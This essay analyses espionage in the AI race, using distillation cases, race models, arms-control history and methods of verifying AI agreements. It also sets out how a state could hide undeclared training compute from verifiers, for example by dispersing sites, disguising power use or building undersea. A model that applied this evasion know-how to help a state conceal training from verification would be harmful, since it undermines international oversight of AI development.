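In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using Claude's outputs to train their own models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek the same month, in a memo to a congressional committee.

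These are the companies' own claims, and outsiders cannot inspect the records behind them. Anthropic's figures do show why distillation is hard to stop. They average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks, so a company has to spot the pattern across thousands of accounts. If it blocks too many, it loses honest customers.

"Theft" also describes distillation less well than Ding's copying. American developers forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, but breaking a contract differs from stealing a file. The developers themselves trained their models on huge amounts of other people's writing, often without permission.

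### Why the public record is lopsided

Most public accusations about AI secrets concern China, including the Ding case, the July indictment in Taiwan and the distillation claims. There is less evidence about partners. The Tokyo Electron case involved a company from a friendly country, and the Alfozan case involves a citizen of one. No court finding that a foreign government stole AI secrets now stands in any of these cases.

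Partners may steal AI secrets more often than public cases suggest, because allies that catch each other spying tend to keep quiet. Suppose rivals commit 100 thefts and partners commit 50. Investigators look harder for thefts by rivals and discover 20 of them, of which the government publicises 16. They discover five thefts by partners, and the government publicises only one, to avoid a quarrel. The public then hears of 16 times as many thefts by rivals as by partners, although rivals committed only twice as many.

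The record also over-represents insider theft and distillation compared with hacking. Prosecutors can try an engineer in San Francisco, but they can rarely arrest a hacker who stays in his own country. Companies may keep quiet about intrusions, as OpenAI did in 2023, because publicity worries customers and investors. They have more reason to publicise distillation, since it supports their case for tighter controls on Chinese competitors.

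Nearly all the reported victims are American or Taiwanese, so these cases are a poor guide to which states steal the most. None of them shows the United States taking AI secrets, but its orders to its intelligence agencies make it hard to believe that it takes none.

### How companies and governments protect AI secrets

Governments have begun by warning the people who hold secrets. On 3 June 2026 the Five Eyes security agencies published a bulletin about Chinese military intelligence officers who pose as recruiters on job websites. NZSIS's *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* says an approach often starts with a harmless question and gradually moves to sensitive ones. The agencies called the joint notice unprecedented, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, ‘Five Eyes’ Allies Warn of LinkedIn China Spying Threat* (2026). Beijing has repeatedly dismissed such claims as "pure fabrication and malicious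 slander", according to Arab News' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026). The warning was aimed mainly at government and military staff, but the same approach could work on an engineer at an AI laboratory.

For the laboratories themselves, the most widely used yardstick comes from RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), its researchers defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should usually stop:

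| Level | Attacker it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort or looking for any easy target |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading states' routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations |

RAND's researchers thought reaching level 5 would take years and probably require government help. No frontier developer is publicly known to have reached level 4 or 5. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures were not meant to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Laboratories may have improved their security since then, but they have good reason to keep the details secret.

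The court cases give some evidence about protection against insiders. Ding copied files for about a year. If the prosecutors are right about Alfozan, he recorded dozens of meetings in three weeks before a routine check uncovered the device. RAND's levels also concern weights, and a company could protect those perfectly while someone secretly recorded its researchers discussing their best methods.

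The US government has offered the kind of help that RAND had in mind. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, gives defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, test defences and strengthen data centres. Companies that find government vetting intrusive can decline. The memorandum lists distillation among the dangers. But Trump told reporters on a visit to China that espionage from Beijing did not concern him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump, dismissing Chinese espionage, adds to counterintelligence concerns* (2026).

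In the same document, Trump told the intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI that threatens American security or "strategic competitiveness". The order covers chips, models, applications and government policy. Officials are to share findings with allies where appropriate, but the order does not exempt allies' technology from collection.

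## How spying changes the race

A spy inside a foreign AI laboratory can steal a training method, or he can report that the laboratory's next model is six months late. The stolen method improves his own country's models and so shrinks the other country's lead. The report improves nobody's technology, but his government learns more about the lead from it and may act differently as a result.

### When a thief narrows the lead

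In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader can maintain a safety level of lead/e, where e is how much a side minds losing. At e = 0.4, a lead of 0.2 therefore gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster. If the follower steals enough to halve the lead, the leader's safety level falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75%. The added danger comes from the victim, which reduces its precautions because its rival is now closer behind.

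Theft is most dangerous when the lead is already narrow. When the lead is smaller than e, losing x of it adds x/e to the chance of disaster. But at e = 0.4, a leader with a lead of 0.8 could lose half of it and still choose complete safety.

If the leader does not notice the theft, it keeps its safety at 0.5, although the follower is only 0.1 behind. The follower can then win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4, which is worth about 0.4 to it, compared with 0.3 for accepting defeat. The chance of disaster is then about 60%, which is lower than 75%, but the victim loses the race. A government that suspects a theft therefore has a reason to cut precautions before it has proof.

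These figures come from a model with a single round, in which neither side can respond to the theft by improving its security or changing its speed. The model also counts only the winner's precautions, although a careless project that comes second could cause a disaster too. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model so that both projects matter. If the winner's safety counts for three quarters of the total and the loser's for one quarter, a leader at 0.5 and a follower at 0.3 give a total safety of 0.45. If the follower steals a safety method that raises its safety to 0.7 without slowing it down, and nothing else changes, the total rises to 0.55. Theft can therefore lower the risk if the thief takes safety research and uses it.

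A narrower lead may also make a desperate follower take fewer risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can use a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. If the states are moderate opponents, the one that is behind uses the technology only if it catches up, so theft would add to the danger. If they are bitter enemies, a larger gap increases the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of the work. Which case applies to the United States and China depends on how much each would mind the other winning.

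### How much stolen technology has helped in the past

The best-known theft of a strategic technology took place between allies. During the Second World War the United States and Britain hid their atomic bomb project from the Soviet Union, which was fighting Germany alongside them. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos with the British team, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union tested a close copy on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test.

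In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that spying had saved the Soviet programme at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. If spying saved 18 months, it cut the American lead by roughly a quarter, from about five and a half years to four. In the example above, losing a quarter of the lead would raise the chance of disaster from 50% to about 63%. The comparison is loose, because the model does not measure capability in years.

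Fuchs could not supply uranium, so the Soviet Union had to find it, refine it and build reactors, and this work largely determined how fast its bomb project moved. A state with stolen training methods but too few chips would also be held back. The Americans also misjudged how much of their lead was left. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one the next month, and Fuchs confessed only after that.

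A single famous theft is weak evidence of what spying usually achieves. East Germany provides a much larger sample, because the foreign intelligence branch of the Stasi, its security ministry, kept a database of what its sources sent home, and the database happened to survive the regime's collapse. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) uses its 189,725 items, covering 1970 to 1989, to study whether stolen information helped East German industry.

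They assigned each item to one or more industries by its keywords, then tested whether industries that received more information went on to narrow their productivity gap with West Germany. They measured total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. They allowed for research activity in both parts of Germany and for how far behind each industry had started.

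The link between spying and growth could be misleading if the Stasi had concentrated on industries that were about to improve anyway. Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only information from people who were already informants at the start, whom the Stasi could not have chosen in response to later events. They also used cases in which an informant suddenly stopped reporting. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the basic comparison. As a further check, they found no effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, which did not receive the stolen material.

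In the 2017 version, an increase of one standard deviation in the flow of information narrowed the productivity gap by 6.9 percentage points. ITIF, a US technology policy think tank, gives 7.3 points in its 2022 summary of the research. The total benefit is less certain. The 2017 paper put the average productivity gap in 1989 at 189% and estimated that it would have been 6.3 points larger without spying. In the published version, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimated that without spying, East German productivity relative to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower. On that measure, the 2017 estimate is only 2% or 3%, so the published estimate is several times larger.

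On either estimate, two decades of industrial espionage left East Germany far behind. The benefit came mostly from a few high-quality items and went mostly to industries already close to the West German frontier. In electronics, the 2017 paper estimated that the gap would have been 562% instead of 416% without the spying. The larger benefit near the frontier supports the view that stolen AI methods help close competitors most.

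Glitz and Meyersson found that East German industries that received more stolen information also did less research of their own, as measured by patents. A state that relies on theft can follow the leader closely but may find it hard to overtake. East Germany turned to spying partly because a Western embargo denied it advanced technology, much as American controls now deny China the best chips. But East Germany had a planned economy with little access to Western trade, and its productivity is at best an indirect guide to a race for a single technology.

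### Watching for a rival to stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said it would be very hard to enforce. Such a pause depends on each side knowing whether the other has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses these remarks to introduce a model of how quickly each side has to find this out.

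Two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits forever. Once both have stopped, that risk is gone and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

Suppose further progress raises a firm's profit at a rate of 50% a year while its rival stands still. If the disaster rate is 10% a year, the firm gains by continuing, but once the disaster rate passes 50%, it does better to stop. When each firm immediately sees what the other does, both stop no later than the point where the two rates are equal. A firm that stops there need not fear being left behind, because it knows its rival will see it stop and then want to stop too.

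Perfect monitoring ends the race but does not make it safe, because the firms stop when it suits them, and by then they have taken most of the risk. If the disaster rate starts at 10% a year and grows continuously at 40% a year, it reaches 50% after about four years. By that time, there is a 63% chance that a disaster has already happened.

Now let news of a stop arrive after a random delay, the detection lag. During the delay, the firm that has stopped falls behind while the danger continues. If the average delay is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping alone, and an endless race becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing course on its own. In a version with constant rates, this happens when the average lag is longer than

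(d − a + b) / (r × a)

where d is the disaster rate, a the gain from a firm's own progress, b the loss from its rival's progress, and r the rate at which the firm discounts the future. With d = 1, a = 0.5, b = 0.25 and r = 0.1, all per year, the limit is 15 years. For a more impatient firm with r = 0.5, it is three years.

Any competent intelligence service should notice within 15 years that a rival has shut down its AI programme. Slow detection delays the reward for stopping, which matters more when decision-makers are impatient. Even if detection takes longer than the limit, the firms might still stop rather than race forever. If monitoring is fast enough, they always stop eventually. But each would prefer the other to stop first, so they may continue past the safe stopping point, though for less time when detection is faster.

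### Why faster detection can make stopping harder

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival may be of a kind that never stops, whatever it sees. Each firm has some degree of trust, meaning the probability it assigns to its rival being rational. The outcomes fall into three zones:

- **Low trust:** the firms race forever in every equilibrium, so disaster is certain.
- **Medium trust:** two rational firms may stop together at once, but they may also race forever, because neither will stop first.
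- **High trust:** a firm may gain by stopping first. This limits how likely two rational firms are to race forever, and the limit tightens as trust grows.

Faster detection makes stopping first less risky, because the other firm reciprocates sooner. But a firm also loses less by continuing until it has proof that the other has stopped, and if both firms wait for that proof, neither will stop.

The table gives the values, in years of current profit, for the same rates as before, with r = 0.1 and about an 8% chance that the rival is rational. In the columns for stopping together and waiting for proof, a rational rival stops today. In the column for stopping first, it stops only when it detects that the other side has stopped.

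| Average detection lag | Stop together | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 1.51 | 1.49 | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| 12 months | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a lag of 30 months, stopping together is worth slightly more than waiting for proof, so two rational firms can agree to stop on the same day and both keep to it. With a lag of 12 months, each firm would rather wait, and stopping first is worth less than racing, so every equilibrium is an endless race. With a lag of six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. As better monitoring shortens the lag, it first rules out an agreement to stop together and later makes it worthwhile for one firm to stop first.

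This example requires so little trust because the technology is extremely dangerous, with a 63% chance of disaster in the first year alone. The improvement at six months is also small. In the worst equilibrium, two rational firms could still race forever with a probability of up to 90%, and even instant detection would lower that maximum only to about 30%. A government would not know which row of the table applied to it, so it could not be sure whether another satellite or informant would help.

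Fudenberg and Koh say only in a footnote that their model may also apply to states, such as the United States and China. The model assumes that firms cannot restart once they stop, which fits states particularly badly because a government that shuts down a data centre can switch it on again. They note that their limit on the race no longer holds if firms can restart. Threats to resume could prolong a race, but they could also persuade both sides to stop earlier.

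### Models that stay hidden until release

In their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed whenever they like. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can. The firms face no risk if they keep level with it, but both are at risk if either gets ahead.

Rivals see a new model only when its developer deploys it, so a firm can cheat in secret between development and release. Suppose safety research advances at half the firms' top speed and models stay hidden for 16 months. A firm that cheats can then gain a lead of eight months' development at full speed before its rival notices. The rival can race in response, but it does not catch up.

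Whether pacing survives depends on the lag and the danger. The figures below use the paper's formula with invented but plausible rates of 10% a year for discounting, 50% for the gain from a firm's own progress at full speed, and 45% for the loss from its rival's.

| Disaster rate when AI is ahead of safety research | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 2% a year | None, even a very short lag is too long |
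| 3% a year | 3.5 months |
| 5% a year | 16 months |
| 10% a year | 3.8 years |
| 25% a year or more | Any lag |

Monitoring makes a difference only in the middle of this range. If the danger is small, a firm gains by cheating even when its rival sees it almost immediately, and if the danger is very large, a firm has reason to pace itself even without monitoring. Even in the middle, monitoring cannot guarantee restraint, because joint racing remains an equilibrium however quickly cheating is detected. The firms still need some way to settle on pacing.

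Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by revealing internal progress, for example to outside evaluators from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A spy in the laboratory can also shorten it, without the firm's consent. But the spy deters cheating only if the side being spied on expects to be found out. A government that believes its laboratories are secure will feel free to cheat, even if a foreign service is reading all their messages. Fudenberg and Koh say only that their results might apply to competition between the United States and China.

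### Knowing how strong a rival is

Learning that a rival has stopped is different from learning how good its technology is. Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities often makes a race more dangerous, but they assumed that the side with the better score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely, and they describe this with a number, m:

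chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × performance lead))

With a performance lead of 0.2, the chance of winning is 55% if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and almost 100% if m is 30.

When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut precautions to get ahead. In a very decisive race, the added danger when states are close outweighs the reduced danger when they are far apart, so public knowledge is riskier than each side knowing only its own strength. As luck becomes more important, cutting precautions gives a state less advantage, and states that know they are evenly matched quickly restore them. A weak state that knows only its own capability restores them more slowly. For one set of values, with e = 0.9, public knowledge is safer once m falls below 6.

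Exaggerated fear of a rival can speed up a race. Albert Einstein, who had urged the US government to look into atomic weapons, later said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built up its missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles, while the Soviet Union had four.

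Emery-Xu and colleagues blame the American build-up on a lack of reliable information, but the United States had over 1,000 such missiles by 1965, so most of the expansion came after it had learned the truth. Good information corrected the American estimate but did not end the race. They also cite Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. The launch showed the Americans that a rival they had underestimated was slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite programme he had let fall behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it.

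Emery-Xu and colleagues reach different conclusions from Fudenberg and Koh largely because they study different kinds of information. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states differ in capability and choose their precautions once, so what they learn can change only that choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, the firms are equally capable, and the outcome depends on how soon one can respond when the other stops. Information is useful there because it allows one firm's restraint to lead to the other's.

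The same spy can report how close a rival is and whether it is showing restraint. If he reports that the rival is only a month behind, his government may cut safety testing, but if he reports that the rival has halted training, his government may halt too. So spying is more likely to calm a race when a government is looking for evidence of restraint than when it is measuring how close its rival is.

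It is unclear how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the new technology refines an existing one. Much recent progress in AI has been of this kind, with developers improving models fairly predictably by adding compute. If the next large advance depends on an idea nobody has had yet, luck will matter more, and knowing a rival's strength should be less dangerous.

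### What secrecy protects and what it hides

A state that discovers spies in its laboratories will usually tighten secrecy. It can vet staff, keep researchers apart and release new models later. In the first example, theft would have halved the lead and raised the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%. If these measures prevent the theft, the chance stays at 50%.

Security measures can also make restraint harder to sustain. In the pacing example with a disaster rate of 5% a year, the longest workable lag in discovering a race is 16 months. A developer that starts hiding its models for 18 months before release, instead of 12, exceeds that limit. Its rival can then no longer count on discovering a secret race in time, even if the developer only wanted to keep thieves out.

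Some protections against spying interfere less with verification than others. Stronger security for model weights stops a thief from copying a model but does not hide that a large data centre is running. But concealing how capable unreleased models are hides what a rival would need to know to judge whether the developer is holding back.

Secrecy alone can also alarm a rival. American physicists began withholding their results on nuclear fission around 1940, as a bomb came to seem possible. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that papers on the subject had disappeared from American journals. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging that the Soviet Union build one too.

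## Using intelligence to check an AI agreement

Flyorov learned of a secret project by noticing that American physicists had stopped publishing papers. A government that signed an agreement limiting AI would also want to know about other countries' secret projects, and it would get much of its information from the services that steal secrets. Before an agreement, intelligence can reveal what the other side would accept. Afterwards, it can help with verification, which means using methods the parties accept to check whether each side keeps its word. States have used intelligence for both purposes in arms control.

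### Reading Japan's instructions

In November 1921 the main naval powers met in Washington to end a race to build battleships. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, wanted Japan to keep six tons of battleships for every ten tons in the American or British fleet. Japan's delegates insisted on seven.

A small American codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley was reading the Japanese delegates' telegrams. On 28 November Tokyo told the delegates to avoid a clash with the United States and Britain. They were to try for 6.5 and accept 6 if they had to, provided the United States did not strengthen its Pacific bases.

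Hughes could therefore hold out for six, and Japan accepted it in December. The treaty gave the United States 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000. At a ratio of seven, Japan would have had 367,500 tons, so the difference equaled one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. Japan did get a freeze on fortifications in much of the western Pacific. Both governments wanted to stop paying for the race and might well have reached a deal anyway, so the telegrams probably affected the terms of the deal more than whether there was one.

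The American government closed Yardley's office in 1929, and in 1931 he published the story in *The American Black Chamber*. The book caused an uproar in Japan. It gave Tokyo a reason to improve its codes and gave opponents of naval limits evidence that the Americans had known Japan's negotiating position. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Yardley's book was at most a small part of the reason, because Japanese naval officers had opposed the limits for years and the army had seized Manchuria in 1931. But the book made the treaty harder to defend in Tokyo, long after the American negotiating advantage had ended.

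### Spying that a treaty permits

The Washington Naval Treaty did not provide for spying on the fleets it limited. After the Second World War, American negotiators wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, but the Soviet government refused because it regarded inspection as espionage. By the late 1960s, satellites allowed each side to count the other's missile silos without sending inspectors.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) put this practice into law. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each for defence against ballistic missiles, with up to 100 launchers at each site. Each side was to check the other's compliance using "national technical means of verification", meaning its own intelligence tools, such as satellites and signals interception. Neither could interfere with the other's tools or deliberately hide things from them. The Interim Agreement on offensive missiles,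 concluded at the same time, has the same rule (text reproduced in Aerospace Corporation, 2021).

The ban on hiding made it easier to establish a violation. If one side covered a launch site to block the view, the cover itself broke the treaty, and the other side did not have to prove what was underneath. However, neither side had to change its existing construction or assembly practices, so a factory could keep its roof. An AI agreement with the same exception would leave a great deal out of sight inside data centres.

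The treaty also required each side to follow international law when using its tools. It did not protect human agents, whom either country could still imprison. An engineer at an AI laboratory recruited by a foreign service would be equally unprotected under a similar agreement.

The two governments could raise doubts in private through a Standing Consultative Commission. Their hardest dispute began in 1983, when American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, and this one was hundreds of kilometres inside the border. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space. The photographs showed where the radar stood and which way it faced, but not what it was for. The Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989.

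The treaty survived that dispute. It ended when the United States withdrew, after giving six months' notice in December 2001, as it was entitled to do. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* dates the withdrawal to 13 June 2002.

### What shows from outside

A training run is harder to see than a radar, but the equipment behind it leaves many signs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list ways for intelligence services to look for an undeclared data centre, one that a party to an agreement hides from the others. The main signs are these:

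| Sign | How a service could detect it | Why it could be misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Satellite photographs | Other industrial buildings look similar |
| Electricity use | Grid records, new power lines or generators | Smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power |
| Heat | Infrared images | Other buildings also run day and night |
| Chip purchases | Payments and suppliers' records | Front companies can hide the buyer |
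| Staff movements | Informants, or experts who change their habits | People change jobs for ordinary reasons |
| Communications | Interception and hacking | The project may use closed networks |

Scher and Thiergart rate satellite images, human sources, financial intelligence and the tracking of experts as highly feasible within a year. By "highly feasible" they mean that there is no major technical obstacle, not that a search would find everything. They have low confidence in most of their ratings, and they assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

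A large site's electricity use is one of the hardest signs to hide. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, launched in 2022, draw about 130 megawatts (MW). That is about as much as 120,000 American homes use, by the conversion they give for smaller sites. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put the figure nearer 150 MW. A government could avoid the public grid by generating its own power, and Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some American aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

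A search would be easier with a reliable list of the world's large data centres, but the available counts are rough. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) still relies on a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. That estimate was probably too low even then, because it missed some company-owned and Chinese sites, and companies have built many more data centres since.

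Researchers outside government can find some of these sites. Epoch AI, a research group, has combined satellite images with building permits and company documents to locate facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. It also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. That figure is a loose upper limit on how many chips somebody could have hidden, but a million chips would be enough for several very large undeclared data centres.

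### What happens inside a known building

Finding a data centre does not reveal whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions, because the building looks the same in satellite images either way. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can even distinguish AI data centres from others.

Measuring power use might help distinguish training from answering questions, because the two load the chips differently. But Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer could disguise one as the other, for example by accepting 20% slower training. A state willing to spend billions on breaking an agreement could afford that. More reliable methods need sensors or inspectors inside the building, which could also reveal secrets.

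Progress in algorithms is even harder to observe. A team that finds a better way to train models doesn't need a new building and may not order new chips, so an intelligence service has to intercept the team's messages or recruit someone who knows about its work. In *Part III* of a series on secure AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect agencies to watch researchers for sudden changes in behaviour that suggest a secret project. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI work or advanced chipmaking. A service could therefore follow many of them, but it would also be spying on many people who had done nothing wrong.

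How long it takes to detect cheating depends on how a state cheats. A satellite may reveal a large new site before its first chip is switched on. If a laboratory secretly tries a better method in a known data centre, its rivals may learn nothing until it releases the model.

### When the site gets smaller

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored sites within the rules, bringing newly made chips under control, and finding hidden computing capacity. They compared eight existing proposals and then asked how each task would change as dangerous work came to need fewer chips. In their analysis, the search for hidden sites would fail first.

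The main reason is cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s, or other chips of equal power, gives off about 10 MW of heat. It fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling equipment. In the United States only about 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so the combination stands out. Smaller sites use ordinary equipment:

| Size in H100s | Approximate power | What a satellite can see | Chance of finding it |
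|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | A large site with heavy cooling | Good, and hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusual cooling for the building's size | Good, unless someone hides it carefully |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very poor |

A computer program that looks for data centres in satellite images gave similar results. It found every test site above 10 MW and missed every one below, but only four were that small. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip boundary rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better with methods they keep secret.

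The amount of hardware needed for a given result is also falling. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that each year better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third, and chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt. If both trends continued, the power needed would fall by a factor of 4.8 a year. A project that needs 130 MW now would need 27 MW after one year and less than 6 MW after two, which is below the level at which satellite detection works well.

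Aarne and Petrie are less worried by this trend because the same improvements also help developers with more compute, who can use them to build even stronger models and defend against weaker ones. An agreement might then need to cover only the largest projects, which are the easiest to detect. This argument works if the danger comes from having the best model, but less well if it comes from a fixed ability, such as helping someone design a biological weapon, which remains dangerous after better models appear.

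A state could also divide a large project among small sites. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, 20 data centres train one model together, each using 5,000 H100s and drawing about 6 MW. A determined government could pay for this even if it made training 30% more expensive. Google has already trained some Gemini models across several data centres, although these were large and had fast connections.

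Dispersal gives investigators more chances, however, because finding one site exposes the violation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intelligence service has an independent 4% chance of finding each of the 20 sites. It then has a 56% chance of finding at least one. If the chance for each site is only 1%, the chance of finding at least one falls to 18%.

Searching for small sites also produces more false alarms, because many ordinary buildings resemble them. Suppose that 20,000 buildings could hold a small undeclared data centre and that five do. A test that flags 95% of the hidden sites and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings would flag about five real sites and 200 ordinary buildings. A government that made an accusation after each alarm would almost always be wrong. It would need a second source, such as a supplier's invoice or an informant, before it took any one alarm seriously.

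Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect the usual methods to work poorly on well-hidden data centres, including those under the sea. Teague and colleagues examined the undersea case and found it possible but unattractive. Seawater cools the machines and hides their heat, but technicians can't easily reach them. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour, and fixing many common faults requires someone to unplug a part or clean a cable.

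Building such a site would also attract attention. Teague and colleagues count perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world that can lay the power cables it needs, and these ships normally broadcast their positions. A state that wanted to hide a site would probably prefer a tunnel or a disguised factory.

For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, so an agreement could track each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if this worked, intelligence services would only have to search for chips that already existed when the agreement began. That search would still be demanding if the agreement allowed only a few chips outside monitored sites. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher,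 Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside such sites.

### From knowing to proving

Suppose American intelligence intercepts a message about a secret training run in China that violates the agreement. If the United States publishes the message, China can work out how it was intercepted and block that method. Other governments have to take the United States at its word if it makes the accusation without releasing the message. The United States may therefore say nothing, leaving a known violation unpunished.

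In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that states can share intelligence with less risk of exposing their sources if an international body receives it in confidence, checks it and acts on it without revealing where it came from. Their main evidence comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civilian nuclear programmes. After the agency improved its protection of secrets, governments gave it more intelligence and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. However, states with good intelligence choose what to pass on, which gives them influence over whom the agency investigates.

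**Syria's undeclared reactor** is a case where the intelligence was correct. Aarne and Petrie cite it as an example of intelligence agencies identifying a site for the IAEA to investigate. Israel had found that Syria was building a reactor in the desert with North Korean help, and bombed the site in September 2007. The United States didn't give the IAEA its evidence, which included photographs from inside the building, until April 2008. By then Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director, complained that nobody had told him while the agency could still have checked. Inspectors found traces of uranium, but the IAEA took until 2011 to conclude that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

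Western intelligence agencies long failed to see the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons and then expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Part of it operated under a civilian organisation, Biopreparat, that also did ordinary medical work. The agencies had suspicions, especially after anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. But they learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Satellite photographs of the institutes could not show whether they were making vaccines or weapons. Photographs of a data centre would likewise not show whether the work inside was permitted.

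The US warning about **Iraq**'s weapons was a false alarm. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, showed the UN Security Council intercepted conversations and satellite photographs. He said that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons, some of them made in mobile laboratories. The claim about the laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi informant of Germany's BND. To protect him, the BND had not let the CIA question him directly, and the Security Council had even less chance to check his account. He later admitted that he had lied, and American-led search teams found no stockpiles after the invasion.

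A mistake like this makes later accusations less convincing. Suppose other governments think there is a 20% chance that a state is breaking an AI agreement. They expect its rival to accuse it 80% of the time if it is cheating and 10% of the time if it is not. An accusation then raises their estimate to 67%. If they instead expect the rival to accuse a state that is complying 40% of the time, because the rival is careless or wants an excuse to leave the agreement, the same accusation raises their estimate only to 33%.

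A government could fairly easily share satellite evidence of a hidden building without exposing a source, because anyone can buy commercial satellite images and Epoch AI's catalogue already uses them. Evidence about a training run or a new algorithm is more likely to come from an intercepted message or an informant. A state could therefore often prove that a rival had built an undeclared data centre long before it could prove what the rival was doing there.

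## How inspection can serve as spying

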